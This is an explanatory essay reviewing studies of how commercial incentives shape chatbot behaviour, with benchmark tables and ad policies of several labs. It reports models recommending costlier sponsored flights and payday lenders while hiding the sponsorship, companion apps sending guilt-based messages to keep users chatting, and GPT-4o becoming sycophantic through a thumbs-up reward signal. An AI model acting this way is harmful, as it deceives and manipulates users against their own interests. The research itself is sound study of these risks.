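*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to try to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, which designers call dark patterns. The researchers gave each prompt once to 14 models from five companies and had three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judge the replies. Two of the patterns are obviously linked to a company's income. Brand bias means making the chatbot's maker or products look better than the competition. User retention means trying to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is.

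The table averages the results by company, with equal weight for each model.

| Company | Type of lab | Models tested | All six patterns | Brand bias | User retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No parent | 4 | 33% | 19% | 64% |
| Google | Embedded | 3 | 52% | 32% | 84% |
| OpenAI | No parent | 4 | 53% | 52% | 80% |
| Mistral | No parent | 2 | 58% | 5% | 79% |
| Meta | Embedded | 1 | 61% | 26% | 97% |

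OpenAI showed the most brand bias and Mistral the least, and neither has a parent company. Google and Meta, which have the most other products to promote, fell in between.

Meta and Google came first and second for user retention. They also took the top two places for "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it. If the six patterns were independent and ownership made no difference, the two companies would take the top two places in at least two patterns about one time in nine. This is weak evidence of an effect, and Meta's figures come from a single model.

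The retention score may also have less to do with income than its name suggests. Mistral 7B, which is free to download and run, scored 93%, although Mistral earns nothing when people chat longer with a downloaded copy. Models learn to write from text by people, so they may sound like a friend without any commercial reason.

Kran and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to have similar rates, and suggested that the rates reflect each company's values and attitude to safety. They also noted that shared training data and methods could produce the same similarity. On some patterns, models from the same company were not very similar. For example, the four Claude models' retention scores ranged from 41% to 84%.

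DarkBench probably misses some effects of advertising, because the patterns it tests for come mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions. It also leaves out the private instructions that companies add to their own products. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them, so the ranking may not apply to current products.

### Brand bias without a commercial motive

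A model may praise its maker even if nobody at the company wanted it to. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write the name of one of two chatbots beside each word. On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o wasn't told which model it was, the figure was 53%, close to chance. When the researchers told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%.

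GPT-4o's preference for OpenAI's products seems to depend on a single line telling the model its identity. If OpenAI had trained it to promote those products, the preference should have persisted when the model was given a false name. Lehr and colleagues found similar results with models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, so the bias is common to models from labs of every type. Whatever the cause, a user who asks a chatbot to compare chatbots may get a slanted answer.

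Models also favour certain products that their makers don't sell. According to *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each recommended their top brand in 70% to 76% of responses to 207 questions. So an outsider who sees a chatbot repeatedly suggest the same laptop can't conclude that anyone paid for the suggestion.

### Models with a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a commercial aim directly by giving one to 23 models. They asked each model to act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but didn't require it to. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one from another airline that cost little more than half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination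 of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. They did so more often for customers who seemed well off (64%) than for those who seemed poor (49%).

In a second test, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and often didn't mention the sponsorship. The table gives results for five of the newer models.

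| Model | Parent company when the model came out | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after bringing up a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None (SpaceX bought xAI later) | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | Alibaba | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | None | 28% | 98% |

Models from companies with a parent recommended the expensive flight 54% of the time on average, the same as models from companies without one. If Grok is counted as a SpaceX model, the averages become 63% with a parent and 39% without, which makes embedded labs look worse. But the same change makes them look better on disclosure, because their models then hid the sponsorship less than 60% of the time, compared with more than 90% for Claude and GPT.

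The ranking of companies also depended on the task. When a customer in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders. Every other model in that test did so at least 60% of the time. But when a student asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve itself, Claude promoted a sponsored study service in 25% of its answers and Grok in 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

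Claude's refusal to promote the loans shows that a model can reject a sponsor's product when it is harmful enough. Anthropic's training probably explains the refusal better than its lack of a parent company, since OpenAI has no parent company either and its GPT-5.1 recommended the lenders 71% of the time.

When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most became more helpful, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more often in nearly every case, sometimes more than 90% of the time. The researchers didn't establish why. A company that wanted honest recommendations would therefore have to test its chatbot as well as write good instructions.

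Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten downloadable models and two from OpenAI, and the main findings held. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials.

The exact figures are less reliable. Maier's team found that small technical choices that the original paper didn't describe could change a result by tens of percentage points. In one early run, the model grading the answers ran out of space before giving its verdict, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% when it should have been far higher. GPT-4o recommended the sponsor 45% of the time, although the earlier results implied about 71%. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime without renaming it.

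Their results also give a good reason not to attribute a model's behaviour to its owner. Alibaba owns two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and has the same revenue model for both, but the first recommended the expensive flight 81% of the time and the second 29%. That gap is almost as wide as the one between Grok and Claude.

Users could protect themselves fairly easily in this test, but only if they suspected that they needed to. When the customer first asked for a neutral table comparing the flights, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the downloadable models and to zero for OpenAI's.

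### Whether people notice

Two experiments with human participants suggest that most people don't suspect when commercial aims change a chatbot's behaviour. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

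| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

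The accuracy scores count people who noticed no bias as zero. Labels and a warning had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. The chatbots seem to have influenced people mainly by making the alternatives sound worse. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. But the experiment left the choice of tactics to the models, so it doesn't prove that the tactics caused people's choices.

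The stakes were low, since a reader who picks the wrong novel loses little. Participants in all groups were about equally willing to keep their book rather than take a dollar, so they may have liked the sponsored books well enough. After the researchers explained the persuasion to them, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Wu's team found large gaps in the flight test, but they hinted that the model should favour sponsors, while Salvi's team told it to persuade. A lab's training may affect how a model responds to a hint but matter much less when the company running the chatbot gives a clear order. However, each model in Salvi's experiment talked to only about 80 people under each set of instructions, so the experiment could easily have missed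 a difference of ten points.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, unlabelled product mentions, or product mentions with a "Sponsored" link. People rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than those with no ads. About half of those who saw the labelled version didn't notice the label. When the model carried ads, its scores fell by two or three percentage points on tests of general knowledge and coding and hardly changed on four other tests. A company that hid ads in its chatbot's answers might therefore see satisfied users and a model that performed almost as well as before.

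The researchers wrote the commercial instructions in all these experiments. The results show what a company could do with current models and roughly how well it would work, but no company is known to have given its general chatbot instructions like these.

### Keeping users in the conversation

Some companion apps already send messages meant to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied six popular apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, including Character.AI and Replika. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 brief chats and ended each by saying goodbye. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that it had more to tell.

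Some AI companion apps respond to users who say goodbye with emotionally manipulative messages that encourage them to stay. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues found that such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more inclined to stop using the app. The companies earn money from subscriptions, purchases and, in some cases, ads, so they have a reason to prolong conversations. But because the researchers observed the messages from outside, they can't tell whether the companies designed them or the models learned them in training.

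An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, when OpenAI had no parent company and the chatbot had no ads. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

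During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, among other things. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

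Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for flattery and had no release test that measured it. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to launch on the basis of these favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics are good.

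This is close to the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which rewards for what an employer can measure draw effort away from what it can't. A lab without a parent company can evidently have this problem too. But the case doesn't show that OpenAI was chasing revenue. Thumbs-up ratings don't measure sales, and a charity that wanted a popular chatbot might have trained on them too. Nearly everything outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present it as an honest mistake.

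The episode also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. DarkBench had found flattery in only 16% of its conversations with an earlier version of GPT-4o.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT, presenting them as a way to make AI accessible to more people (The Hacker News, 2026). The company was also short of money. Search Engine Land reported that its revenue was running at about $20bn a year, against more than $1.4tn in infrastructure commitments, and that Sam Altman had earlier warned that ads could erode trust.

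Besides its limits on data and sensitive subjects, OpenAI promised to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers and not to put revenue or the time people spend using ChatGPT ahead of their experience. It also said it would always offer a plan without ads, though *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that OpenAI did not rule out ads on other paid plans.

If OpenAI keeps these promises, its ads will be much more like the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, which barely changed what people chose, than like the persuasive one. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few people dismissed the ads. These results are mildly reassuring about ads that users can see, but they would mean little if OpenAI put ads in the answers themselves, because Tang's participants preferred answers with hidden ads.

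Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began and explained why in the New York Times. She didn't object to all advertising, but she was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had no other agenda. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules, but thought the income would give the company a growing reason to loosen them.

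By September OpenAI was planning more ad formats and wanted to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, but it didn't explain what that meant. Native advertising usually means ads that look like the material around them, so the phrase gives Hitzig's prediction some support. However, OpenAI could introduce new formats and still keep ads out of the answers.

Anthropic made the opposite choice days before OpenAI's test began, promising in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would show no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It argued that if a user mentioned sleeping badly, an assistant without advertisers would explore the possible causes, while one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. It added that even ads outside the answers would encourage a company to maximise the time people spend chatting, when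 the most useful conversation might be short.

Refusing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. Anthropic did not rule out changing this policy, but said it would be open about its reasons if it did. A business that builds a shopping assistant on Claude can still give it sponsors, and in Wu's tests Claude then usually hid the sponsorship.

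*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google shows ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI summaries in its search engine, and draws them from advertisers' existing campaigns. In this respect Google, whose parent company depends on advertising revenue, has gone further than OpenAI. Gemini still had no such ads in October. The difference between the two Google products is probably due to people already expecting ads in a search engine.

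ChatGPT's free plan now carries ads and its more expensive plans don't. Comparing these plans would test the effect of the revenue model better than any comparison between companies, because they have the same owner. A researcher could ask the same shopping questions on both, using the same model where OpenAI allows it, and check whether the free answers favour advertisers more. Differences in ownership or training methods couldn't explain such a result.
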